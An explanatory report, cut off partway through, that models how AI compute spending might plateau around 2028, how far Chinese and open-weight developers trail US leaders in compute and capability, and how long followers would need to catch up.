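# How AI followers would catch up with the leaders after a spending plateau, and what that would mean for safety, competition and regulation

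## How spending drives frontier compute and what a plateau would change

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months to adjust a large language model's billions of numerical parameters until it predicts its training data well. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The largest run on public record produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that this run took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Developers also need chips for experiments and for inference, which means running finished models for users, so a company's total compute is much larger than the amount it uses for any one run.

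More compute lets a developer train a bigger model on more data, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, describes the resulting performance gains as consistent. Each further gain, however, requires multiplying compute again rather than adding a fixed amount. In the discussion under Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on what happens when AI funding stops growing, one participant called this a "logarithmic slog at an exponential expense". The factor by which compute grows each year therefore matters more than the absolute increase. Compute for the largest language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), a total rise of roughly 10,000-fold.

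Most of this growth came from leading developers spending more money. If their yearly spending stopped rising (a spending plateau), their compute would eventually grow only as fast as chips improve, and any company or state that kept raising its budget would gain on them. No such plateau has happened yet, so everything here about what would follow one is calculated from the measured growth rates below, some of which have wide margins of error.

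### Three factors that multiply

Two models from Epoch AI's table of training costs illustrate how much of the growth in compute came from higher spending. Training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3.1×10^23 FLOP, which cost about $2 million. Training Grok 4 took 5×10^26 FLOP, which cost about $500 million (both costs are in 2023 dollars). Compute rose 1,600-fold while its cost rose 250-fold, so a dollar bought a little over six times as many operations in 2025 as in 2020. Compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 per year, the product of a 2.9-fold rise in spending and a 1.44-fold rise in operations per dollar.

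Current estimates for the frontier as a whole are somewhat higher. Epoch AI's November 2026 figures show training costs growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Together, these would increase compute by a factor of 5.2 a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch measures directly.

Part of the rise in cost comes from longer runs. Epoch AI spreads the cost of a cluster over the time a run occupies it, so training for six months instead of three on the same machines doubles the cost of the run without anyone buying a chip. Epoch AI also estimates that training times have grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves 2.5 for spending on bigger clusters, and the whole thing reads:

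2.5 (spending on bigger clusters) × 1.4 (longer runs) × 1.49 (chip performance per dollar) ≈ 5.2 times a year

Bigger clusters account for about 55% of the growth in frontier compute, better chips for about a quarter and longer training runs for the remaining fifth. These shares are measured on a logarithmic scale, where the factors add up instead of multiplying.

This split is approximate because the three trends cover different years and come from separate datasets. The cost trend in particular has changed. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown by a factor of only 2.4 a year since 2016, with an interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Chips could not plausibly improve fast enough for that growth in spending to produce fivefold annual growth in compute.

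The same growth can also be split by physical quantities instead of money. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a run grew 1.69 times a year, the speed of each chip 1.41 times and the training time 1.53 times. Multiplied together, these give about 3.6, a bit below the 4.2 that Epoch AI found for training compute over the same period, because many models lack a figure for at least one factor. Longer training accounts for about a third of growth here, more than in the split by money. Faster chips also cost more, so performance per dollar rises less than chip speed. Nvidia's GB300 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 at 5.5 times the price, or about 37 times the performance per dollar.

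Making training runs longer will stop helping, whatever happens to budgets. A developer planning a very long run could have a stronger model by the same date if it started later, with newer chips and better methods. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months and expects frontier developers to reach it around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Banks now forecast a spending plateau for 2028, and by then the growth factor from longer runs will probably already be close to 1.

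If spending also stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar improves, and its yearly growth falls from fivefold to about 50%. Nesov reached a similar result by estimating the cost of individual training systems. The raw speed of the largest systems was growing by a factor of 3.55 a year. If that continued, a 2028 system would cost $140 billion, which Nesov considered just about plausible. A 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which Nesov did not expect to happen unless AI had become far more capable by then. With flat funding, growth falls to a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, repeating the 2,000-fold scaling of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

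The fall would take time, because a leader with a flat budget could still move chips from inference or experiments to one big run. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* points out, though, that a run cannot keep taking a larger share of the available compute forever. A flat yearly budget also adds new chips to the ones already running, so the installed stock would keep growing for some years.

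### How much a flat budget buys

The hardware rate is the yearly growth in the compute that a constant budget buys. Epoch AI estimates it at 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%, and every later calculation about a plateau uses the 49% figure. To get it, Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025 by what buyers paid for them in constant 2025 dollars, then fitted an exponential trend.

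The improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over most of the spending. Twelve quarters of data with one big product change in the middle are weak evidence for a forecast into the 2030s. The figure also covers only the price of the chips, not the servers, networks and buildings around them, and it is based on specification sheets rather than performance in use. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is less than an outside buyer would pay.

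Earlier estimates were lower. Rahman (2024) estimated about 30% a year in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, and Epoch AI's study of training times used 35%, with an interval of 25% to 47%. Nesov compared the full cost, including buildings and networking, of two generations of training system two years apart. The older cost about $45,000 per H100 chip, and the newer about $55,000 per Blackwell chip, which is 2.5 times as fast. This implies an improvement of 42% a year, a rough figure based on two data points, but one that includes the costs that the 49% figure omits. A range of 1.3 to 1.5 times a year seems fair.

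Over five years, growth of 1.3 times a year multiplies a leader's compute by 3.7, and growth of 1.5 times a year multiplies it by 7.6. That twofold difference makes it seriously uncertain when a follower would reach a given amount of compute. Both increases are far smaller than the 3,000-fold increase that five more years on the present trend would bring. The same hardware improvement also lowers a follower's costs. A run that cost $500 million in 2025 would cost about $135 million five years later at the lower rate and about $66 million at the higher one.

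A plateau could change the rate, since the price of a chip includes the seller's profit. One reply to Nesov argued that Nvidia's margins would mostly disappear by 2030, cutting the cost of data centres that use its chips by 30% to 60%. Another reply put the avoidable margin at no more than 60% of a system's full cost and pointed out that it can be cut only once. At a growth rate of 1.4 times a year, even a 60% cut would be worth less than three years of growth. Prices can also rise. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that the hourly price of a rented chip had risen by about 30% that year because supply was tight. A renter with a flat budget in such a market falls short of the hardware rate, at least for a while.

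### Why forecasters expect spending to level off

That same newsletter, from May 2026, contains the best structural argument that the present pace must end. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. The rest served other AI companies, advertising and recommendation systems, and cloud customers. While this headroom lasts, a leading lab can grow faster than the chip industry by taking over compute that others would have used.

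Suppose two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year, as OpenAI did through 2025, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year and reaches about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For the labs to keep quadrupling, the total would have to quadruple too, which would require capital spending to more than double each year, even after allowing for better chips. Epoch AI starts from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of the world's yearly output, so spending would have to pass $2 trillion in 2028 and $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI concludes that such spending is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

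Epoch AI admits that the shares in this argument are tentative, and the 20% example is an illustration. A lower starting share would only delay the slowdown by a year or two, while the long contracts that tie up much of the remaining compute could bring it forward. In either case, growth would only have to slow to the pace of the whole industry. A plateau would also require the industry's spending to flatten.

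Several banks now forecast something close to a spending plateau in 2028. UBS expects capital spending by the largest cloud companies to grow 76% in 2026, 25% in 2027 and only 6% in 2028, according to a July Reuters report, *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026). JPMorgan's strategists Tarek Hamid and Nathaniel Rosenbaum forecast in November that AI-related capital spending would almost double in 2027, to $1.4 trillion, and that its quarterly growth would slow sharply or flatten out by early 2028, as the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 reported in *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声？* (2026). For 2028, Morgan Stanley forecasts 12% growth for cloud companies and Capital Economics forecasts a fall of about 10% in AI investment, according to the Chinese news site 环球网 in *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026).

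The reasons spending might plateau are mostly financial. One fund manager told Masoni that capital spending was using up almost all of the cloud companies' cash flow. The companies have therefore turned to borrowing, but lenders have become less eager. Investors bid for nearly five times the value of the bonds on offer in February, but less than twice the value by July. The Bank for International Settlements warned in June that disappointing returns could cause a sudden withdrawal of financing and a long bust. Local opposition is also growing, and in July New York became the first US state to halt construction of large new data centres, for one year.

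A milder slowdown is also possible. In *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, the investment firm Apollo gave the consensus forecast for AI capital spending as about $1 trillion in 2026 and roughly $2 trillion by 2030, an average growth of 19% a year. Combined with the hardware rate, this would make the amount of compute bought grow by 1.5 to 1.8 times a year. That is far below the recent pace, but followers would still be trying to catch up with leaders whose compute was growing.

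### Plans that still point up

Forecasts for 2027 vary widely, and many are much higher than UBS's. The research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in capital spending at nine American and Chinese cloud companies from 50% to 60%, which would bring the total to more than $1.5 trillion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. JPMorgan's equity analysts expected 69% growth at seven American companies, 龙 reported in September in *摩根大通：“开源冲击”、“AI安全”都不是问题*. Both forecasts are compatible with growth stopping in 2028, but spending would then level off at a much higher level than UBS's forecast implies.

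The leading developers have no plans to stop either. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Internally, OpenAI expects its data centre capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to more than ten in 2027. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was $433 million in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

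Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. It examines the case of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme when its yearly revenue was running below $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to it. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover losses on most of the debt that pays for chips if Anthropic stopped paying, and the bulk of that guaranteed debt carries 5.75% interest. Lenders without that protection, who are also repaid last, still put up $4.5 billion at 8.5%. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the scheme to more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. These loans are good evidence of lenders' willingness in early 2026 but weaker evidence about 2028, because the lenders are betting on the revenue growth that the pessimists doubt.

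Forecasts of a slowdown also have a poor record. Early in the decade CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argued that growth in compute could not last long and might already be slowing. It pointed to the cost of training, the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. Most of the 1,600-fold rise in compute from GPT-3 to Grok 4 came afterwards. Two of those three reasons reappear in today's forecasts, but spending now has less room to grow. GPT-3 cost $2 million to train, so spending could still double many times. At $1 trillion a year far fewer doublings are left, so a plateau is likely around the end of the decade, even if 2028 turns out to be too early.

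A plateau would not automatically help the followers, who gain ground only if they keep raising their budgets after the leaders stop. The forecasts describe total spending by large companies, and whatever stops the leaders could stop others too. A credit squeeze, for example, would hit weaker borrowers first. Some companies outside the United States already show small signs of caution. 环球网 also reported that Alibaba may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centres, and that Tencent is weighing the likely return on its 2028 AI spending.

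## Measuring how far followers are behind

A forecast of when followers will catch up depends on how far behind they start, which analysts measure in three ways. The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. The capability lag is how long ago the leader's best model was as capable as the follower's best model is now. The score gap is the difference between the two models' results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. These measures can give very different results. In 2026 they put Chinese developers at around a tenth of the American leaders' compute or less, about six months behind in capability, and only 3% behind in one widely reported comparison of scores.

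At fivefold growth a year, a leader needs about 17 months to multiply its compute by ten, so a tenfold compute gap represents much more than a six-month lag. Followers make up much of that lag by copying methods and by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Converting the compute gap directly into months therefore overstates how far behind followers are, and estimating their compute from the quality of their models greatly overstates how many chips they have.

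### Compute ratios for companies, sites, training runs and countries

The compute ratio suits questions about resources, such as when a follower could pay for a training run of a given size. Companies use different chips, so the comparison needs a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in this unit is its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Peak speed doesn't account for memory, networking and software, so two companies with the same total can get different amounts of useful work from their chips.

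Developers rarely publish chip counts, so Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's from its data centre capacity, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Based on the power needs of Nvidia's servers and an assumed mix of chip generations, that is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Dividing the $16 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute that year by plausible rental prices gives a similar total. xAI had an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, most of them in its two Colossus data centres in Memphis.

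How far Anthropic trails OpenAI depends on the measure. Epoch AI's estimate that Anthropic had at least 1 million H100-equivalents puts OpenAI ahead by a factor of up to 1.7. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, which makes the ratio 1.4. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was a little over 40% of OpenAI's, a ratio of nearly 2.5. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic's spending rose late in the year, which would explain a low annual bill alongside a high year-end capacity. A forecast that starts at the end of 2025 should use capacity, because the 2025 bill includes months when Anthropic had far fewer chips.

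Google owns roughly 5 million H100-equivalents of compute and Meta roughly 2.3 million, each more than OpenAI rents. Both also use their compute for advertising and recommendations, and Google rents much of its compute to cloud customers. Epoch AI's first guess is that about half of each company's total goes to frontier AI. Google's AI lab therefore may not have the most compute of any lab, even though Google clearly has the most of any company.

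The best public comparison for Chinese developers is of compute spending. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Anthropic therefore spent more than twenty times as much as the smaller spender of the two, and OpenAI spent even more. The essay uses a tenfold disadvantage as its round figure for a "compute-poor" developer. Alibaba and ByteDance are much bigger companies than either start-up, so their gaps are probably smaller.

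Another way to measure the gap is to compare single data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and will reach 141,000 in early 2028. In a companion article, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI put the site at about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, which makes Colossus 2 about 14 times as large. This ratio matters for the largest run a developer could train in one place, but it is a poor guide to national totals, because a country can spread its chips over many smaller sites.

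Horinger's estimated cost of $6.4 billion is about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, while Nesov's figures for Nvidia's Blackwell systems imply about $22,000. The two estimates come from different methods, but the difference is large. A Chinese company that matched an American rival's budget and bought Huawei chips would get perhaps a quarter to a third of the compute, so comparing spending can make such a follower look closer than it is.

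Ratios of training compute are the least useful measure for ranking developers. In Epoch AI's dataset, Grok 4 took 5×10^26 FLOP to train, 33 times as much as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max (1.5×10^25) and about 50 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro (9.7×10^24). Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released six months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's capability index with about 1/86 of the training compute. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. OpenAI's GPT-5, at a speculative estimate of 6.6×10^25 FLOP, took only about seven times as much compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro. The size of training runs matters mainly for laws that set thresholds in FLOP.

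Between countries, the ratio depends on whether one counts the chips a country makes, owns or uses. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's supply chain compares how much high-bandwidth memory, a component that every large AI chip needs, Huawei and Nvidia can obtain. Nvidia has 73 times as much in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's output of computing power in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

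Chinese developers are far less than 200 times behind in the compute they use, because they also have Nvidia chips, some of them rented abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for large amounts of this overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the rule works, the gap in compute used will widen towards the gap in domestic chip production.

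### Capability lags in months

The capability lag shows more directly what a follower's models can do and how long only the leaders have a dangerous ability. Epoch AI measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

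On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed closed ones by an average of three months up to October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026. The open-weight lag was much shorter than the Chinese lag, even though the best open-weight models were themselves Chinese by 2026.

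The estimated lag depends partly on the method. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as level with an older leader if it scored higher in at least 5% of these trials. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the average lag rises from four months to six if they have to score higher outright.

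The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The leaders gain 14 points a year, so they need about seven months to gain 8. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. Four months is probably the low end of the range for early 2026, with a central estimate of six or seven months.

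Government testers have found similar lags in their own tests. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

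Chinese experts disagree about whether the gap with the US is narrowing. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said it had shrunk to two or three months. Zhipu's Tang Jie has said it may be widening.

### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model, and many commentators took it as proof that China had caught up. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (reported in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with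 U.S*). But Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model did real work.

Later evidence points to a lag of months rather than weeks. An unofficial ECI score put K3 between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic and exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models. The blogger thezvi reported that score in *On Kimi K3* and gave a median guess of six months for the lag, with a minimum of four. The post also cites Ryan Greenblatt, who estimated that K3 was about eight months behind in pretraining, the initial and most general stage of training. Moonshot conceded that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

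Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models in cybersecurity. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, K3 never built an attack that could run arbitrary code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. But these results may overstate K3's overall lag. One explanation that thezvi discusses is that Moonshot distilled K3 partly from Claude models that refuse such tasks, so there was little to copy.

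K3 therefore lowered the central estimate from about seven months to about six. Because K3 was in line with the trend, it is better evidence that the lag is steady than that it is shrinking.

The episode also shows why the date of a measurement matters. A follower's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model and then grows by a day every day until its next release. If each release arrives six months behind the frontier and releases come six months apart, the average lag is nine months (the lag at release plus half the interval). Estimates made in the week of a launch always measure the lag near its shortest, a problem that Epoch AI's daily averages avoid.

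Intervals between releases may now lengthen. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects its interval to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. By the same arithmetic, that would add at least three months to its average lag, even if each model were no further behind at release. Z.ai has already missed its November date for GLM-5.5, partly because American developers have become better at blocking distillation, and the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months.

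The effect should be smaller for China as a whole, because one company's release can fill a gap left by another. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max followed K3 by two weeks and appeared to match or exceed Fable 5 on benchmarks, according to Business Standard (2026). But a rule that restricts chips for every Chinese developer could slow them all.

### Percentage gaps in benchmark scores

Headlines most often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, calculated that Chinese models trailed American ones by 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, the gap fell to about 3%, according to China Daily. But the same article quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which had already put the gap at only 2.7% in March.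 Bloomberg Intelligence's figure was not close to that until months later, so the two organisations cannot have been measuring the same thing.

Percentages like these depend heavily on the choice of test. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 allow a direct check, because the same models took every test:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Best American model tested | Gap as a share of the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 1% |
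| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 4% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public programming tasks) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 16% |
| PortBench (private programming tasks) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 48% |
| ExploitBench (building software attacks) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 63% |

The mathematics and science tests are saturated. Good models answer nearly every question correctly, so these tests can't show a large gap however much the models differ. If an average gap includes many such tests, it will shrink over time even if the follower doesn't catch up on hard problems. A percentage gap is fine for comparing two models on one difficult test, but it has no unit of time and can't be used in a forecast. A gap in points on a scale such as the ECI can be used, because the leaders' speed on that scale is known.

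### Why the lead is probably larger than it looks

Several errors make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do. Z.ai, for example, placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on PortBench, whose tasks Z.ai could not have seen, CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. Moonshot also ran all of K3's published tests at the maximum effort setting, which typically uses far more computation per answer than other developers' tests do.

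The measured lag is also too short because it leaves out unreleased models. Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, and leading developers sometimes hold back their strongest ones for safety or commercial reasons. The difference can be large. On ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 57%, while the publicly released GPT-5.5 scored 41%. If a leader uses a model internally for three months before outsiders can test it, the true lag is three months longer than the measured one.

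A more basic problem is that the capability lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. That depends on how fast the follower improves. A follower 8 points behind on the ECI needs seven months if it improves by 14 points a year, and 14 months if it improves by 7.

A spending plateau would further distort the lag measured in months. Suppose the leader slowed from 14 index points a year to 7 and the follower stayed exactly 8 points behind. After a little more than a year at the new speed, the measured lag would have doubled from seven months to 14, making it look as if the leader were pulling away. Calculations about a plateau should therefore start from compute ratios and index points, and convert to months only at the end.

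### Starting values

The ratio of ten for Chinese developers is the least well-supported entry below, because it is based on the spending of two start-ups and a round figure from Epoch AI. The capability ranges cover evaluations up to the summer of 2026, before the latest chip rule.

| Quantity | Comparison | Starting value | Range | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio, companies | OpenAI to Anthropic, end of 2025 | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.5 | Estimated from power, chips and spending |
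| Compute ratio, companies | OpenAI to xAI, end of 2025 | 2.6 | 2.4 to 2.8 | Estimated from power and known sites |
| Compute ratio, companies | Leading American developer to a Chinese developer, 2025 | 10 | Up to 50 for a start-up | Assumed, from spending |
| Compute ratio, single sites | Colossus 2 to Horinger, November 2026 | 14 | Not available | Estimated |
| Compute ratio, training runs | Grok 4 to Qwen3-Max or DeepSeek V4 Pro | 40 | 33 to 52 | Estimated, partly speculative |
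| New chips, domestic supply | Nvidia to Huawei, 2026 | 200 | Falls to 100 by 2028 | Modelled |
| Capability lag | Best Chinese or open-weight model behind the best released American model | 6 months | 4 to 8 months | Measured |
| Index gap | Best open-weight model behind the best closed model, early 2026 | 8 points | 7 to 11 points | Measured |
| Speed of the frontier | Yearly rise in the highest ECI score since September 2024 | 14 points | Not available | Measured |

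## Calculating when followers match the leader's compute

A starting ratio and two growth rates are enough to calculate when a follower reaches parity, the point at which it has as much compute as the leader. Call the compute ratio R, the factor by which the leader's compute grows each year gL, and the same factor for the follower gF. If R is 10, the leader grows 1.5 times a year and the follower 3 times, the ratio halves every year, from 10 to 5 to 2.5 to 1.25, and drops below 1 during the fourth year. In general, the ratio after T years is R × (gL/gF)^T. Setting this equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives the catch-up time:

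T = ln R / ln(gF/gL)

There is a solution only if the follower grows faster than the leader. If they grow equally fast, the ratio never changes.

### Better chips help both sides equally

During a spending plateau, the leader's compute grows only at the hardware rate, a factor of about 1.49 a year. If a follower buys the same chips at the same prices, its compute grows by that factor multiplied by its own spending growth. The hardware factor cancels out, so the follower's compute relative to the leader's grows as fast as the follower's spending.

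Suppose a leader has a flat budget of $50 billion a year and a follower starts with $5 billion. If both get 49% more compute per dollar the next year, the leader still gets ten times as much at those budgets. The follower matches the leader's compute only when its own budget reaches $50 billion, so the date doesn't depend on how fast hardware improves, which is very uncertain.

The table shows the results for R = 10, roughly the ratio between a leading American developer and a Chinese one. The last column covers an easier target, matching the compute the leader had when the plateau began.

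| Follower's yearly spending growth | Years to parity | Years to the leader's compute at the start of the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 5.8 |
| 1.25 times | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 2 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Errors in the starting ratio have a limited effect on the catch-up time. If the follower doubles its spending every year, a ratio twice as large adds exactly one year, and even a start-up that is 50 times behind would catch up in 5.6 years. Errors in spending growth matter much more, especially when growth is slow. A follower whose spending grows 1.25 times a year instead of 1.5 needs more than four extra years to catch up.

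These catch-up times also depend on the leader's budget staying flat. In the consensus forecast that Apollo published, AI capital spending rises by 19% a year until 2030. If the leader's spending grew at that rate, a follower that doubled its spending every year would need 4.4 years to catch up instead of 3.3. A follower whose spending grew by 25% a year would need 47 years, so in practice it would never catch up.

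### Reaching the leader's old compute comes sooner

The leader's compute at the start of the plateau is a fixed target, so all of a follower's gains from better chips help it catch up. With a flat budget, a follower's compute grows 1.49 times a year and reaches the target in 5.8 years. If the follower also doubles its spending every year, its compute grows 2.98 times a year and reaches the target in 2.1 years, when its budget is still less than half of the leader's.

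The flat-budget follower never catches up with the leader, but within six years it can do anything the leader's starting compute made possible. This date matters more than parity to anyone worried about what a certain amount of compute allows. Unlike parity, it depends heavily on how fast hardware improves. If hardware improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, the follower needs 8.8 years, and at 1.5 it needs 5.7.

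Frontier scale means training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, so the threshold rises whenever the leader trains a larger model. A developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute is already at frontier scale. One that starts with a hundredth and doubles its spending every year reaches frontier scale after 3.3 years and matches the leader's compute after 6.6.

These dates assume that a company's training runs use a fixed share of its compute, but both leaders and followers can change that share. If a follower has a hundredth of the leader's total compute but puts 30% of it into one run, while the leader puts in 10%, the gap between their largest runs is 33-fold, and the follower reaches frontier scale in 1.7 years. Leaders can also raise their share. In an analysis of how long AI investments take to complete, Epoch AI expected that leading labs could keep raising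 training compute fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slowed. Each such year would widen the gap in training compute 1.7 times if the follower's compute was growing 2.98 times a year.

### Weaker chips and a later plateau

Chinese developers may have to rely on Chinese chips, in which case hardware progress would no longer cancel out, because leaders and followers would be using chips that improve at different rates. If the performance per dollar of Chinese chips improves by a factor of only 1.3 a year, a follower that doubles its spending every year would increase its compute 2.6 times a year and reach parity in 4.1 years instead of 3.3. It would have to raise its spending by 15% a year just to keep the gap from widening.

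The 1.3 figure is an assumption, but Huawei's plans make slow improvement plausible. Huawei intends to quadruple the performance of its AI chips by late 2028, but Epoch AI points out that the next manufacturing process available to its supplier SMIC fits only 20% more transistors into the same area. Most of the gain must therefore come from putting more silicon into each chip, which makes the chip more expensive and more likely to have a defect.

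Switching to weaker chips would also set a follower back at the start. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 delivers 3.4 times as much peak performance per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, if the Huawei chip costs about $20,000. For a follower that had been buying Nvidia chips at R = 10, the ratio for new purchases would jump to 34. With the slower rate of improvement as well, parity would take 6.3 years. The initial setback accounts for more than two of the three extra years. It would hurt training more than inference, because much of inference depends on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the two chips may offer equal memory speed per dollar.

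All of these times start from a plateau that has not begun. OpenAI and Anthropic are still increasing their compute spending three- to fourfold a year, so a follower that doubles its own each year falls further behind by a factor of roughly 1.75 a year. After two more years, the ratio would rise from 10 to about 31. If the leaders then stopped increasing their spending, the follower would need another 4.9 years to reach parity. If the plateau began at the end of 2028, in line with the banks' forecasts, parity would come in late 2033. Each further year of growth by the leaders would delay parity by 1.8 years, made up of the year itself and 0.8 years to recover the lost ground.

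### The chips a leader already owns

So far, compute has meant what a company gets from one year's budget. A company that owns its chips also keeps using the ones it bought in earlier years, so even a flat budget adds to its stock.

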